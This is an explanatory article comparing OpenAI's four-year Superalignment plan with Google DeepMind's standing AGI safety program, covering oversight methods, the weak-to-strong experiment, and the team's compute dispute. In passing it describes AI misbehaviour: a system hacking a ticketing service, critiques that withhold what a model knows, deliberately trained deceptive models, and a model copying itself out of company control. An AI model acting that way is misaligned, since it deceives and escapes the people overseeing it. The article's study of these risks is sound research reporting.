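# Google DeepMind's standing AGI safety program compared with OpenAI's four-year superalignment plan

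## What are the two programs, and how do they differ?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the most capable AI systems, have both employed researchers to work out how people can control AI that outperforms them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set up a Superalignment team in July 2023, gave it four years to reach its goal, and disbanded it in May 2024. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has had safety teams for years without setting a completion date, and in April 2025 it published a long technical plan for their work.

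### The problem both programs address

Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend, even when they cannot check its work. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's short public introduction to its plan, gives the example of a person who asks an AI system to book cinema tickets. The AI might get the tickets by hacking into the ticketing system and taking seats that other people already hold, which the person did not intend.

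The usual way to prevent this kind of behaviour is to have people judge what a model does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method for chatbots, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. A rater who sees only the booking confirmation would rate the ticket purchase highly, while one who reads the log of the system's actions could spot the break-in and mark it down. But if the system knows far more about computer security than the person reading the log, and the break-in looks like ordinary traffic, that person would approve it and training would make such break-ins more likely.

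A harmless example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. Dragan and colleagues recall that when it played its Move 37, even Go experts did not see how good the move was. Go has a final score that shows who played well, but much of the work that people would like to hand to AI, such as research proposals or long pieces of software, has no such score, or has one only after the damage is done.

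The two companies agree on this diagnosis. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI wrote that people will not be able to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves, so training methods that depend on human supervision will stop working. Google DeepMind's full plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), adds that the difficulty grows as the gap in capability widens, especially when the AI works at machine scale and speed. As part of the remedy, both companies proposed having AI systems help people judge the output of other AI systems. OpenAI called this scalable oversight, and Google DeepMind calls it amplified oversight.

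The size of the gap depends on how capable the AI is. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Dragan and colleagues define it, is AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. Shah and colleagues plan for a stricter level, Exceptional AGI, meaning a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans.

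People still disagree about where current systems fall on this scale. Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's co-founder and Chief AGI Scientist, said in September 2026 that it was too early to declare AGI achieved, although executives at Nvidia and OpenAI had recently done so, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He still forecast a 50 per cent chance of "minimal" AGI by 2028.

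### A four-year goal and a program without an end date

OpenAI's superalignment team was a time-boxed program, meaning a research effort with a stated goal and a deadline. Its goal was to solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, gave the deadline as mid-2027 in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

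OpenAI's superalignment team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good as humans at alignment research, and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work on aligning superintelligence. To align this first system, the team wanted to develop a training signal for tasks that people find hard to evaluate, automate the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model, and test the whole process on models it had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

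OpenAI also said it would count the effort as a success if its evidence and arguments convinced the machine learning and safety community that the problem was solved. This standard is demanding but vague, since a research community has no procedure for declaring itself convinced. OpenAI did not guarantee success, but hoped that even a failed attempt would help others plan.

Google DeepMind's safety program is a standing one, with permanent teams and no completion date. Its main group for technical work on existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe) is the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, or ASAT, according to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026). The AGI Safety Council, which Legg leads, analyses risks from AGI and recommends safety measures. Shah and colleagues present their plan as a research agenda with many open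 problems, and they expect it to change. They find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030. Because mitigations might be needed by then, they aim to have measures that the company can put in place quickly at any point.

| | OpenAI's Superalignment team | Google DeepMind's AGI safety program |
|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2023 | No single launch date; predates the 2025 plan by years |
| Stated goal | Solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment | Build AGI without severe harm to humanity |
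| Capability level aimed at | Superintelligence | Exceptional AGI |
| Deadline | Mid-2027 | None |
| Resources pledged in public | 20% of the compute secured by July 2023, over four years | No stated share of compute |
| Leadership | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Shane Legg for the AGI Safety Council; Rohin Shah and Seb Farquhar report for ASAT |
| Status in autumn 2026 | Ended in May 2024 | Active, in a company under reorganisation |

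OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power, or compute, that it had secured by the date of the announcement. The pledge did not cover compute it acquired later, and Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge. The superalignment team lasted less than a year. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, dates its end to May 2024, days after both leaders had left.

Google DeepMind's program is still active. In July 2026, Shah and Farquhar described current work across seven research areas and invited applications for open positions. In September, Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, a venue for essays on AGI. One of its opening essays, by Shah and Anca Dragan, was about keeping the reasoning of AI systems readable.

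The company around them was changing, though. In early August 2026, Demis Hassabis was moving from leading Google DeepMind to serving as its chair and as chief scientist of the parent company, Alphabet, while Koray Kavukcuoglu was taking over operations, including the development of the Gemini models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Google Shakes up AI Division as DeepMind Chief Shifts Role* (2026). Late that month, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google planned to move about 90 people who work on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and closer to the company's lobbying and policy staff. Some inside the company feared that the group would lose independence. Although the headline calls it a safety team, the group is separate from ASAT, but the move shows that permanent teams can also be put under different management.

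### The programs had different targets

OpenAI's team aimed to align superintelligence. Google DeepMind's 2025 approach covers Exceptional AGI and leaves novel risks from superintelligence to future work. The two programs therefore address different tasks.

Both companies started from uncertainty about the pace of AI and drew opposite conclusions. OpenAI said it chose the more difficult target, aligning a much more capable system, because it could not tell how fast the technology would develop. A method that can align superintelligence should also work on most earlier systems. But nobody has a superintelligence to test the method on, so researchers have to argue from experiments on much weaker models.

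Shah and colleagues reasoned that if powerful AI may arrive soon, the most useful safety measures are those that fit the way companies already train models. They put off addressing the special risks of superintelligence because nobody yet knows which new capabilities would cause them, and mitigations are much easier to design once that is known. This approach depends on capabilities growing without large sudden jumps. A jump could bring those risks before anyone had prepared for them.

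The two programs' targets overlap, at least in the early stages. OpenAI's first milestone, an automated researcher of roughly human ability, is no further off than Exceptional AGI and may well be nearer. Shah and colleagues include in their target AI with some concepts and skills beyond human understanding. They expect oversight to work on systems moderately stronger than the overseer, even if it would fail on a superintelligence. If superintelligence is developed, they expect AI systems that people have already aligned to help align their successors, which is close to the second half of OpenAI's plan.

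The two programs differ in how much weight they give to automating alignment research. OpenAI made the automated researcher the centre of its plan. Shah and colleagues discuss that choice directly and say they see automation as a way to speed up alignment research, not as its primary aim.

Google DeepMind's plan is also broader. It covers misuse, where a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, while OpenAI left misuse to other teams. It also includes monitoring and restricted access, which are meant to stop a misaligned system from doing severe harm if alignment fails. If such a system tried to cause a disaster and a monitor stopped it, Google DeepMind's plan would have worked, but the Superalignment team would still have had to solve its main problem, which was alignment.

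Since then ASAT has moved further from OpenAI's target. Shah and Farquhar write that the team used to favour alignment approaches that it thought could scale to superintelligence, and stayed away from Gemini's day-to-day priorities. It now does part of its alignment work with the Gemini teams because it thinks current models probably resemble the ones that will speed up AI research.

This limits what a comparison of results can establish. OpenAI's team ended about ten months into its four-year plan, so its failure to solve superintelligence alignment is little evidence of whether four years would have been enough. A safety measure that works in today's Gemini is a real achievement, but it is weak evidence that anyone could control a superintelligence.

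### What "holding up better" could mean

The two programs can be compared on whether they survived as organisations, produced usable results, changed course in response to evidence, and influenced what their companies released. Counting solved problems would not show which arrangement was better, because the programs worked on different problems.

Survival is the easiest criterion to check, but it favours a standing program almost by definition, since a fixed-term one is supposed to end. It is fairer to ask whether each program lasted as long as its own plan required. OpenAI's team needed to last until mid-2027 but ended well before then, while ASAT has lasted so far. Survival alone is weak evidence of success, though, because a safety team can also survive by never obstructing anyone.

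A usable result is one that somebody can apply, such as a product safeguard or a test that other researchers can run. ASAT's work on probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity, would count because the team helped build them into Gemini's protections against misuse. The program as a whole is harder to judge than OpenAI's plan because it has no deadline. Anyone could have checked in mid-2027 whether OpenAI had solved the problem, but outsiders have to assess Google DeepMind's results one by one.

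Changing course is only a merit if evidence prompted the change. ASAT had good reason to move most of its interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, away from a leading technique, because the results had been mainly negative. The reason for its shift towards current Gemini models is less clear. Shah and Farquhar give research reasons, but a company that wanted more help with its products might have pushed for the same move. A team with a fixed deadline can also change course as it learns. OpenAI expected its team's research priorities to "evolve substantially" within the four years.

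A safety team's influence over releases matters most for safety and is the hardest to observe. The best evidence would be a model that the company delayed, altered or withheld because its safety researchers objected. A written policy is weaker evidence, because the company can revise it. Google's Frontier Safety Framework links dangerous capabilities in its models to security and deployment measures. Shah and Farquhar credit it with getting the company to start on protections well before it needed them, which is plausible, but they are describing their own team's work. OpenAI's compute pledge offers indirect evidence, because a team that cannot get the computing power its company publicly promised probably has little hope of delaying a product launch.

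A team that tries to stop a release may also lose the argument and then its place in the company, so it may not last as long as a team that never tries.

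## Why did OpenAI set a four-year goal, and why did the team end within a year?

Leike told AXRP that OpenAI's earlier alignment team had two halves. One aligned the company's most capable models, such as GPT-4, and the other studied problems that existing models did not yet pose. Once ChatGPT became a big product, the first kind of work spread to other teams and grew to involve probably more than a hundred people. The second half became the Superalignment team, which did not work on current products or decide which models OpenAI released. It had about 20 members in the summer of 2023, and Leike doubted that it would pass a hundred within the four years.

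He expected AI systems, rather than a group of that size, to do nearly all of the work of solving the problem.

### How the plan was meant to work

Leike pictured the automated alignment researcher taking over one type of task at a time, while people focused on the rest. If AI did 99 or 99.9 per cent of the tasks, the same few people could oversee a hundred or a thousand times as much research.

He sorted the tasks into two groups. The first is ordinary machine learning engineering, such as writing and running the code for an experiment. He expected the AI industry to automate this work anyway, because it also makes models more capable. The team's job was to automate the second group, which is particular to alignment, such as deciding which experiment would improve oversight or what to do after finishing a paper.

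In Rob Wiblin's interview *Jan Leike on OpenAI’s massive push to make superintelligence safe* (2023), for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leike said the team had to make a model that could do research trustworthy enough for people to rely on its results. Many people had thought the plan was to build a very good AI researcher, but Leike said such models were coming whether or not OpenAI built them. An untrustworthy one might write a paper recommending a safety technique that gave AI systems more power over people, and human reviewers might miss the flaw.

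Leike also told Wiblin that he did not know how to align a superintelligence, and that perhaps no living person could work it out. Aligning the next generation of models seemed much easier to him. If people managed that, and the new model was as good at alignment research as they were, it could work on aligning its own successor, and so on up to superintelligence. At each step, people would need enough confidence in the newest model to let it do the research. The danger is that an unnoticed mistake at one step becomes part of the method for the next.

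The first link was therefore the one that mattered most, and OpenAI's three-part procedure of training, validation and stress-testing was about getting it right.

For training, the team needed a way to judge research that people find hard to judge. Leike relied on the principle that checking work is easier than producing it. People are bad at finding bugs in code, for example, but they can usually confirm a bug that a second model's critique points out. With that help, people can supervise harder tasks, including training better critics.

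Daniel Filan, who interviewed Leike for AXRP, suggested that people might accidentally train the critic to write critiques that only sound good, and then use those critiques to train the next critic. Leike agreed that this was one of the main things to find out, and proposed measuring it. Researchers would plant a subtle flaw in a good answer and count how often a person with AI help found it. They would also train a copy of the model to tell the flawed version from the original. If the copy could do this reliably but the model's critiques seldom mentioned the flaw, then the model had information that its critiques were not giving its supervisors.

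Validation had to use tests that the model had not already been trained to pass. Leike's main candidate was interpretability. Earlier in 2023 OpenAI researchers had used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of what each neuron in the much smaller GPT-2 responds to. He conceded that most explanations were poor, since most neurons do nothing that people can easily describe. But the method could cover a whole model, which no team could do by hand. He also wanted to train two models by different methods and compare their answers.

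In the stress test, the team would deliberately train a model to deceive people for a harmless aim, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase, and see whether the oversight and interpretability tools detected the deception. The team would not try to repair the model. The purpose was to learn how hard it is to produce a model that deceives consistently and passes every test.

Critics objected that a system able to do creative alignment research, with a detailed understanding of how AI deceives people, would already be dangerous, and that aligning it would require solving the hard problem first. Leike answered that the system would not need long-term goals, because people could give it small, self-contained tasks and combine the results. This might make it less efficient, but OpenAI could accept that because an internal research tool does not have to compete in a market. He also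 proposed measuring each model's dangerous skills, such as copying itself out of the company's control, and comparing them with its usefulness for research.

Leike's answer is more convincing for tasks like writing code for an experiment than for the alignment-specific tasks his team meant to automate. Filan pointed out that choosing the next experiment requires some grasp of the overall goal. Leike replied that people could describe the goal in the prompt and judge each suggestion, without training the model on how the whole project turned out. He considered this an empirical question, since nobody knew which skills would appear first as models grew.

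### Leike's case for a date

Leike gave AXRP three reasons for choosing four years: he wanted a goal that was really ambitious, that the team felt it could reach, and that would produce a result in time to be useful even if AI progressed very fast. A ten-year program might have had a better chance of finding an answer, but superintelligence might already exist by then. OpenAI had written in its announcement that superintelligence could arrive within the decade.

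He gave Wiblin a similar answer about why companies did not simply stop. A halt would need agreement from the leading laboratories, new startups, and the firms that make chips and chipmaking equipment. He did not rule this out, but he wanted alignment research to succeed even without extra time.

Working back from mid-2027, Leike set two interim milestones:

- After two years, in mid-2025, the team should have a good idea of which techniques could align the automated researcher, and most of the remaining work should be engineering.
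- After three years, in mid-2026, the automated researcher itself should be mostly done.

This schedule left about one year for aligning superintelligence, which everyone involved regarded as the harder problem. The schedule makes sense only if the automated researcher is extremely productive. Leike talked about running the equivalent of millions of virtual employees.

The date also depended on how fast models improved. The team had tried many times to use GPT-4 for alignment research, but it was not smart enough to help much. If models were still too weak in 2027, Leike said, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. If superintelligence looked likely to arrive sooner, the team would have to change its plan. The project would plainly fail only if capable models existed without the techniques to align them.

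Filan asked what would happen if the team failed. "We have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal," Leike said, adding that the team was accountable for it. He said the next steps would depend on whether the world could find more time and whether the approach had been wrong from the start, and admitted that this was "a pretty high-level answer". He did not mention any outside body that would judge the result, or anything OpenAI would have to stop doing if the team failed.

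Leike put the chance that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence at 85 per cent, up from about 60 per cent a year earlier. Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that gave the plan 15 per cent, but that was for success within four years. Leike was optimistic partly because language models learn a great deal about human values from their training text, and partly because reinforcement learning from human feedback had worked so well. He did not think this method would work on superintelligence, but it was the first alignment method anyone had seriously tried on a real product, and he would have become more pessimistic if it had failed.

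He had also worried about commercial pressure. A company might finish a model that was probably safe while a few experts still had doubts, and every week of delay would lose the company a fortune. If the experts had only inconclusive results, each further week of delay would be harder to justify. He proposed getting much better at measuring how aligned a model is.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

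In December 2023, five months after the launch, the team published its best-known result, which concerned a gap in the training step. People will never check everything a powerful model does, however good AI critics become, so they need to know how it behaves on unsupervised tasks. They will also sometimes give it wrong feedback, and a model trained on that feedback might learn the intended task or learn to reproduce their mistakes.

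No superhuman model existed to test this on, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman AI.

They first trained the small model on a task using correct answers, and had it label a fresh set of examples. Its labels contained many errors. They then trained the large model on those labels. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. This gave three scores, which they combined into one measure, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

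PGR = (large model's score with weak labels − small model's score) ÷ (large model's score with correct answers − small model's score)

Suppose the small model gets 60 per cent of the answers right, and the large model gets 90 per cent after training on correct answers. If the large model gets 75 per cent after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap, so the PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than the small model, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it did when trained on correct answers.

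Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. The tasks were chess puzzles, predicting which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, and 22 standard language tests on subjects such as ethics and common sense.

On the language tests, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model of roughly GPT-2's ability supervised it. GPT-4 could outperform its supervisor because it had already learned most of what it needed from its original training text, so the labels only had to indicate which task to perform. Larger models also copied fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones, which surprised the researchers because they were training the models to imitate the supervisor's labels.

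The researchers added a term called a confidence loss to the training objective. It strengthens the large model's own confident predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on the language tests from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. When the two models were close in size, it helped little and sometimes made the results worse.

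In chess, large models recovered almost none of the performance gap when supervised by the smallest models, but more than 40 per cent in some cases where the two models were close in size. Passing the supervision up through two models of intermediate size improved the results, which gives some support to Leike's idea of aligning one generation at a time. This method brought only small gains on the language tests and none in predicting preferences.

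The method did worst at predicting preferences, the task closest to how companies train chatbots. The large model usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap and almost never more than 20 per cent. When it was much larger than its supervisor, it often improved at first, then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data, as it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models unless researchers found new techniques.

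The researchers acknowledged that their experiment was far from the real problem. GPT-4 had learned from text written by people who could do these tasks well, but no such text exists for abilities beyond the human level. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, which would make it easier for them to copy human errors than it was for GPT-4 to copy GPT-2's. The researchers also checked their methods many times during development against correct answers, which nobody supervising a superintelligence would have. They did, however, set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tests until late in development.

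OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary for general readers, overstated the work by presenting it as a way to "control strong models with weak supervisors". The experiment measured how accurately a cooperative model did a task after flawed training. It did not test a model that was trying to mislead its supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a follow-up paper, lists that possibility among the problems still open.

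Other groups also worked on the method. The research group EleutherAI tried several ways to improve the results and found that only the confidence loss showed possible signs of helping consistently. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described nine copies of its Claude model working on the same problem. The copies recovered 97 per cent of the gap between two small models, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers. However, Claude's best method brought no statistically significant gain when Anthropic tried it on a much larger production model.

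OpenAI also announced a $10 million grants program for outside alignment research in December 2023. More papers by team members appeared after the team had closed. One, in June 2024, was about training a version of GPT-4 to find bugs in code, much as Leike had described to Filan. Another, the same month, used a new method to find patterns inside GPT-4 that people could interpret. These papers show that the team had been working on several parts of its plan at once, although none of this work came close to producing an automated alignment researcher.

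### What the compute pledge covered

Leike told AXRP that the team's main bet was to "turn compute into alignment". With more computing power, the team could produce better critiques, explain more neurons and, later, run more copies of the automated researcher. A small team might therefore achieve a great deal with a large share of OpenAI's chips, but without them it would have lost much of its reason for being at OpenAI.

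Leike said OpenAI settled on 20 per cent because the share had to be large enough to show that the company was serious. OpenAI also needed compute to train its leading models, so a much larger promise might not have been realistic. "Secured to date" meant all the compute the company could already use and everything it had on order. Leike thought this was the largest single investment in alignment anyone had made, and that it might exceed all the others combined.

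The wording of the promise gave OpenAI a lot of freedom in how to keep it. OpenAI promised the compute to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and called the new team its "chief basic research bet" on that problem. It expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their work towards the 20 per cent. It also promised the compute "over the next four years" without saying how much would come in each year. Leike said that the team still had to work out how to spend it wisely and might end up needing much less. Low spending in the first months would therefore not have broken the promise, but turning down the team's requests is harder to reconcile with it.

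### What is on the record about the end

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, who sat on the board, voted to dismiss him and gave him the news. After the staff rebelled, Sutskever said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board.

Sutskever testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026), he confirmed writing a memo to the board in 2023 that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He said he later signed the letter calling for Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

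Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* adds that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before Altman's dismissal. If so, he already had doubts about Altman when OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, whose budget would depend on Altman and the executives under him. The complaints that came out at the trial concerned honesty, management and resistance to board oversight. They do not show that a dispute over the team's compute led to the dismissal.

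Sutskever announced his departure from OpenAI on 14 May 2024, and Leike posted "I resigned" within hours (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI’s leadership shakeup continues*). Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, and that he was leaving for a project that mattered to him personally. But that Friday, Leike wrote in a series of posts that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute.

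OpenAI then closed the team. In the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reported that the company reassigned the roughly 25 people who remained to other work. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm.

The team had been losing people before that. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a main contributor to the weak-to-strong paper, had left, reportedly fired for leaking information. Kahn counted at least six safety researchers from various teams, besides Sutskever and Leike, who had left in recent months.

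### What unnamed sources told Fortune

Most of what is publicly known about the compute shortage comes from about half a dozen people who spoke to Kahn anonymously. They said they feared losing their jobs or their OpenAI shares. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company, though Altman said it had never taken back anyone's shares and was changing the terms.

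All of the sources said that the team never received anything close to the promised share. It got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra capacity between reviews, but the sources said that senior managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

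According to Kahn's source, nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20 per cent every year, 5 per cent every year, or perhaps 1 or 2 per cent for three years and the rest in the fourth. In 2026 the New Yorker reported that the team had received about 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware, according to a summary by the newsletter Tech Brew. That is well below 5 per cent a year, but it matches the third reading, under which OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing until 2026 and still said it was keeping its promise.

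Five sources said the team's access to compute got worse after the board crisis, while another said the compute problems had been there from the start. The five believed Sutskever had been the only member of the team with enough political influence to win arguments over its budget. The sources said he had no access to the team's work after November and no part in directing it, although some press reports had suggested he went on leading it remotely.

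Both accounts could be partly true, since a team already short of compute could have ended up with even less. Leike's public complaint about "the past few months" fits the majority view. But if OpenAI was holding back compute while Sutskever was still on the board, as the minority view holds, the crisis cannot have been the original cause.

The evidence for a large shortfall is fairly strong. Several people described it independently of Leike's public statement, and OpenAI did not respond when Kahn gave it the chance. The weak-to-strong paper is not evidence against a shortfall, because its experiment mostly adjusted models OpenAI had already trained, which takes far less computing power than training new ones. According to one of Kahn's sources, the shortage held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

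Managers' reasons for refusing the requests are much less certain. They may have placed little value on the research, or had too few chips for everything the company wanted to do. They may also have had less reason to listen to the team after its best-connected member tried to remove the chief executive.

### The arguments over the closure

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike in a joint post that OpenAI had to "keep elevating" its safety work as its models became more powerful. They described an approach based on rigorous testing, security and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean putting much more weight on testing models in development and less on theoretical work about future ones.

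There is a reasonable case for that, because researchers who work alongside the people building a model can try their ideas on it sooner. Leike had given close contact with other teams as a reason for doing the work at OpenAI, and he had hoped that the team's techniques would help align GPT-5. But he had also set up the team to work on problems that current models do not have, and a company that judges its safety researchers by their usefulness to the next release may have little patience for such work. The reply left unclear who would now be responsible for the four-year goal. OpenAI later created other safety teams.

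Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, concluded in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024) that the company had either abandoned safety for profit or never meant its warnings about AI. He rejected the possibility that the team had become unnecessary, because Sutskever and Leike were among the leading AI researchers and could easily have moved to other work at OpenAI if their project had been obsolete.

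Salib's argument about Leike is sound, since Leike said he left because of the company's priorities. It is weaker for Sutskever, who had lost his seat on the board and, if Kahn's sources are right, had not worked with the team for six months. Sutskever had reasons to leave that were unrelated to whether OpenAI took safety seriously. Salib is more convincing when he says that ten months was too short for the company to have learned that the danger it described in 2023 had gone away.

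None of these people claimed that the team had fallen behind in its research. Leike resigned a year before his first milestone was due and three years before he would have had to tell the public whether the team had met its goal.

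## How is Google DeepMind's safety program organised, and how has it lasted?

DeepMind, the London company that became Google DeepMind, has had an AGI safety team since 2016, according to a recruitment notice Rohin Shah wrote for Google DeepMind in early 2025. That was seven years before OpenAI announced its Superalignment team. DeepMind's team has changed its name, its place in the company and much of its work since 2016. It also remained in place when DeepMind's leaders, partly out of concern for safety, tried and failed to break away from Google.

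### The founders and the ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Shah wrote that the founders were already interested in AGI safety at the time, when the field consisted of little more than the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He was answering people who suspect that AI companies pay for safety research to ward off regulation or attract idealistic staff and donors. He argued that showing an interest in AGI safety in 2010 was clearly bad for anyone's prospects, so the founders had nothing to gain by faking it.

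The association was useful, though. Hassabis first mentioned DeepMind in public at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's annual conference. According to 1843's *DeepMind and Google*, a magazine article based on 25 sources, he had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the event. Thiel's firm invested more than $2 million in early 2011. Shah's argument also covers only the founders' motives, not Google's.

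Google bought DeepMind in 2014, reportedly for about $650 million. The founders feared for their independence but wanted the money for research, and the sale came with a promise of an ethics board. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, describes Suleyman as the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for an ethics and safety board, but expresses doubts about his political skills.

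An ethics board could have had a say in how Google used AGI, unlike a team of researchers. But when Dragan and colleagues described Google DeepMind's safety bodies in April 2025, they named two councils led by the laboratory's own executives and did not mention an ethics board.

### The attempt to leave Google

In 2015 Google reorganised itself under a new parent company, Alphabet. Hassabis wanted DeepMind to become a separate company within Alphabet, as Google's self-driving car unit, now Waymo, soon did. People familiar with the effort later told reporters that he believed AI would be developed responsibly only if DeepMind was free of Google's need for profit. At a staff retreat in Scotland in 2017, he and other leaders told employees they planned to break away.

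Alphabet's executives refused to let DeepMind become independent. They thought AI was too important to the company, and they pointed out that DeepMind, unlike Waymo, had only one customer, Google. British company filings show that all of DeepMind's revenue in the five years to 2024, more than $7.8 billion, still came from other parts of Google.

Around 2019, according to people who knew of the talks, an OpenAI executive proposed that if either company came close to AGI, it should tell the other, and the two should then work together. OpenAI wanted to make sure that neither cut corners on safety. DeepMind turned the proposal down, as Hassabis preferred to carry on alone.

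ChatGPT's success in late 2022 ended the talk of DeepMind's independence. A reviewer of Mallaby's book quotes Hassabis telling Mallaby a few months later, "This is wartime." In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. The Verge's *Google’s big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team* names Hassabis as head of the new Google DeepMind and Jeff Dean, Brain's former leader, as chief scientist. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress".

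Hassabis gave up on a separate company and gained control of nearly all of Google's advanced AI work. This was a gain for people worried about safety, because someone who shared their concern now ran the laboratory that built Google's most capable models. But that gain depends on Hassabis staying in the job, whereas a separate company would have kept its independence under a new leader.

The safety team probably survived these changes because it was a research group funded through DeepMind's budget and could do the same work whether or not Alphabet gave the laboratory independence.

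### Researchers who worked at both companies

Elon Musk invested in DeepMind before Google bought it, and said he did so to keep an eye on AI. In 2015 he helped found OpenAI, and several of its early researchers came from DeepMind. According to former colleagues, some of them thought a non-profit was a safer place to develop AI than a division of Alphabet.

Jan Leike worked at DeepMind before he joined OpenAI in 2021. While at DeepMind, he and Legg published an early version of reinforcement learning from human feedback with OpenAI researchers. At OpenAI, Geoffrey Irving was lead author on a 2018 proposal to have two AI systems debate in front of a human judge. He then moved to DeepMind, where debate became a large part of the safety program, and later left for the British government's AI Security Institute.

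Leike took a belief in human feedback to OpenAI, Irving took the idea of debate to DeepMind, and each company then built on work that had started at the other. This makes it hard to explain the programs' different outcomes by the quality of their ideas.

### ASAT and the teams around it

By 2024, DeepMind's Alignment and Scalable Alignment teams had become ASAT. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024), Shah, Farquhar and Dragan described ASAT's place in the company. Dragan and colleagues described the two councils in 2025.

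| Body | Led by | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety and Alignment Team (ASAT) | Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, with Shane Legg as executive sponsor | Technical work on existential risk from AI |
| Gemini Safety | Part of Dragan's wider organisation | Safety training for current Gemini models |
| Voices of All in Alignment | Part of Dragan's wider organisation | Alignment techniques that allow for different values and viewpoints |
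| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg | Analysing AGI risk and recommending safety measures |
| Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) | Lila Ibrahim and Helen King | Reviewing projects against Google's AI Principles |

An executive sponsor is a senior manager who backs a team without running it day to day. ASAT had two groups, AGI Alignment and Frontier Safety. AGI Alignment included subteams for amplified oversight and for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to trace a model's behaviour to particular parts of its inner workings. Frontier Safety developed the Frontier Safety Framework and tested models for dangerous capabilities.

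OpenAI put its research on future systems in one team and left the alignment of current models to others, while at Google DeepMind, Dragan was in charge of both. If ASAT found a problem likely to appear in later models, it could take it to the people who trained Gemini within its own organisation. The drawback was that ASAT and Gemini Safety had to share one manager's attention, and Gemini usually had a release coming up.

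Shah accepted that this kind of pressure exists. In the 2025 notice he wrote that some people with a say in Google's decisions do not take AGI safety seriously, and that more urgent matters can take priority over it. He thought both were obviously true to some degree, and that the question was how much harm they did.

He was less worried about bureaucracy. He wrote that Google's procedures sometimes hold up a project for silly reasons, and that if the project is important, the team takes the matter to more senior managers. This causes delays, but researchers can work on something else while they wait. That is a reasonable answer for research papers, but it is less reassuring for a safeguard that has to be ready before Google releases a model.

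By July 2026 ASAT was working more closely with the rest of the company. Shah and Farquhar write that much of Frontier Safety used to happen inside ASAT and now involves a huge number of teams across Google. ASAT also works with Google's security staff on systems that monitor the AI agents the company uses internally. A newer group within ASAT, called Deep Alignment, does the joint work with the Gemini teams.

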